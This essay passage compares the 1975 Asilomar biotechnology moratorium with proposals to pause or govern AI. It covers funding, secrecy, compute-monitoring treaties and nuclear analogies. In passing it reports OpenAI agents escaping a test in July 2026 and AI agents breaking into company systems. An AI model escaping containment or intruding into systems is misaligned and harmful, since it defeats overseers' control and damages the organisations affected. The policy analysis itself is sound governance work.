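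Defenders can use the same models as attackers, so the outcome depends heavily on who acts first. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that attackers will probably have the advantage, because many organisations struggle with basic security and an attacker needs only one weakness. Defence research may not make up for this. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, looked at 1,162 papers on attacking or defending AI systems that 16 reviews had cited, and found 1.24 attack papers for every defence paper. In another 21 surveys the average ratio was 2.15. Zhang doesn't think the numbers have to be equal, and they cover attacks on AI systems, not attacks carried out with them. Still, the imbalance is a reason to doubt that publishing a weakness will automatically attract enough people to fix it.

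Shevlane and Dafoe warned researchers against fitting their norms too closely to the technology of the time. Their questions have held up better than their 2020 answers, and any laboratory that uses the questions will have to answer them again for each generation of models.

### Grace's comparison with AI safety

In 2015 Grace investigated whether preparing for the dangers of advanced AI was hopeless. After talking with Alexander Berger of the charity evaluator GiveWell, she listed six features that made the work look unpromising. She then checked whether Asilomar had shared them, since success despite them would be encouraging.

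Four features matched fairly well. The danger was new, though she thought it less new than the danger from AI, and it was hard to assess. Most of the precautions were useful only if the danger was real, and nobody could safely learn by making mistakes. The other two features didn't match. Eminent biologists had led the effort in the 1970s, while AI researchers rarely led the work on AI risk in 2015. The biologists were dealing with experiments they could already do, whereas the AI work concerned events people expected in fifteen years or more.

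AI now resembles recombinant DNA more closely on both of these points than it did when Grace made her list, because senior AI researchers have signed the July 2026 statement on pacing AI development and Dario Amodei now fears that a disaster could come within a year.

But that list didn't include the size of the field or the money at stake. Grace discussed them separately, among the things that seemed to have affected the outcome at Asilomar. She cited Martin Rees, a British astronomer, who suspected that the small size of the field had made a voluntary agreement easier, and that stronger competition and commercial pressure would make one harder today. Since 2015, the AI field has grown and attracted more money, so it now differs even more from recombinant DNA in both respects.

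### Size, money, secrecy and rival states

In an undated comment on an online forum, Josh Thorsteinson argues that a voluntary moratorium on AI probably wouldn't work. He writes that molecular biologists in 1975 were few and mostly American, while AI researchers are numerous and spread around the world. The biologists also stopped for only a few months and expected to resume, he says, whereas an effective AI pause might need to be much longer and have no end date.

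The difference in size may be smaller than it looks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, but that the leading companies have only around 5,000 technical staff. They reached the staff figure by adding up the contributors listed for six prominent models, 2,708 in all, and allowing for companies that don't publish such lists. They also report a common belief that only a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced work. A group that small could hold a meeting, but its members work for competing companies in more than one country, and a pause among them would leave thousands of capable people free to catch up.

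Money is a bigger difference. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* contrasts the university scientists of the 1970s with today's AI developers, most of whom work for private companies. Paul Berg, quoted by Blue and Hogan, thought in 2008 that publicly funded scientists should work out rules with the public as early as possible, because once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late". The contrast isn't complete. Cobb's *Money and murder* (2025) reports that companies sent representatives to the 1975 conference, and Stanford had already applied for its patent. Biotechnology companies also later followed the NIH guidelines, but those guidelines let them make insulin, the product they wanted to sell. A slowdown in AI would restrict AI companies' main products.

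Secrecy makes it harder to detect cheating on a pause. A biologist who broke the 1974 moratorium would have had to publish the experiment to get credit for it, but AI companies can profit from research they never publish. Harvard International Review notes that OpenAI withheld details of how it trained GPT-4, citing competition and safety. If OpenAI and its rivals had all promised to pause, they couldn't have relied on published papers to check that the others were complying.

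Scher and colleagues propose that governments track computer chips instead, because training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised ones. Under their draft treaty, inspectors would monitor every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Much of this monitoring scheme comes from nuclear arms control, and the biologists of 1974 needed nothing like it.

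A rival state that ignores a pause also matters more in AI than it did in biology. The Soviet Union's secret weapons programme took no discoveries or customers from the American biologists who had paused, and most of them didn't know about it. AI companies and governments watch their rivals closely. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

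Which older case is most useful depends partly on whether the danger is an accident or deliberate misuse. The biologists at Asilomar designed their precautions for researchers who wanted to avoid accidents. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that when harm comes from a defect in a technology, its developers can delay publication until they have fixed it. Their example is the Morris worm, and the OpenAI agents that escaped from a test in July 2026 are a similar case. Asilomar's method of matching experiments to containment seems a good guide for such tests, but it's a poor guide to stopping a criminal who has downloaded an open-weight model, because the criminal won't follow the precautions.

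### Asilomar as evidence

Scher and colleagues also cite Asilomar in their draft treaty, as evidence that scientists "may voluntarily agree to research prohibitions". This is true, but it doesn't mean that such prohibitions hold. The draft doesn't rely on volunteers, because governments would have to punish people who broke the ban. But the biologists gave up a few experiments so that they could continue the rest, while the treaty would forbid, possibly for decades, research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable, which is the main thing AI companies do. Asilomar is weak evidence that researchers would accept a ban on that scale.

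*Mutual Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the Asilomar conference to argue that careful controls needn't slow science, since decades of research followed "without a single documented public health incident". But Grace found that the feared hazards barely existed, so the safety record might have been just as good without the controls. Progress also continued partly because the NIH kept loosening them. At most, the case shows that temporary controls on a fairly safe technology do little to slow research.

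Blue and Hogan think AI researchers have copied the conference's faults. They make three charges against the 2017 meeting at Asilomar, where researchers and executives drew up principles for AI:

- It promoted longtermism, a movement concerned with protecting people in the distant future, and drew attention away from existing harms such as surveillance and discrimination.
- Only invited people could take part, and leading critics such as Timnit Gebru and Safiya Noble were absent.
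- The people behind it had a financial interest in AI.

In one respect they consider the 2017 meeting worse than the original, because the biologists had at least discussed laboratory risks that they understood.

The criticisms about who took part are hard to answer, and they also apply to some later efforts, such as the White House safety accord of September 2026, which was an agreement between the president and six companies. The criticism about distant dangers is weaker now. In 2024 Blue and Hogan could describe the dangers discussed in 2017 as abstract and largely unknown, but two years later AI agents had broken into companies' computer systems. Surveillance and discrimination are still problems, though, and people can work on both kinds of danger.

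Less hopefully, Posner (2026), in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, compares AI researchers to the scientists who built the atomic bomb, who understood the risks better than anyone but had no power to impose limits. The signers of the July statement are somewhere in between, since Amodei at least could slow down his own company.

### Using an analogy without predicting the outcome

Hatz (2025) answers the objection that the cases are too different to compare. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology and found that many used the comparison in ways that don't require the two technologies to be closely alike.

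Some researchers borrowed concepts from nuclear strategy. One group adapted mutual assured destruction, the idea that two nuclear powers won't attack because each could destroy the other, into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals deter one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects. Others drew lessons from failures. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology, partly because it seemed designed to preserve America's lead. An AI agreement that locked in one country's lead might fail for the same reason. The differences between nuclear technology and AI can be instructive too. Inspectors can track uranium much more easily than software, which is one reason researchers turned to tracking chips.

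Hatz also found that old proposals make bold ideas for AI easier to discuss, but a misleading comparison can just as easily make a bad idea respectable. The review shows how scholars use the nuclear comparison, but it can't show that the policies they draw from it would work. Hatz also acknowledges that history provides a single case and no way to see what would have happened otherwise. This limit applies equally to Asilomar.

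These limits matter more for predicting whether AI companies would keep a promise to pause than for making a particular decision. A laboratory deciding when to publish a dangerous result can learn from software that a publication deadline is useful only if somebody can write a fix and get it to users in time. It can then ask who would do that for its own result and how long they would need.

The plasmid group at Asilomar needed people who knew more about epidemics. For a meeting about AI and hacking, the equivalent experts would include the volunteers who maintain open-source software, and they would be worth inviting whether or not a pause on AI could ever work.
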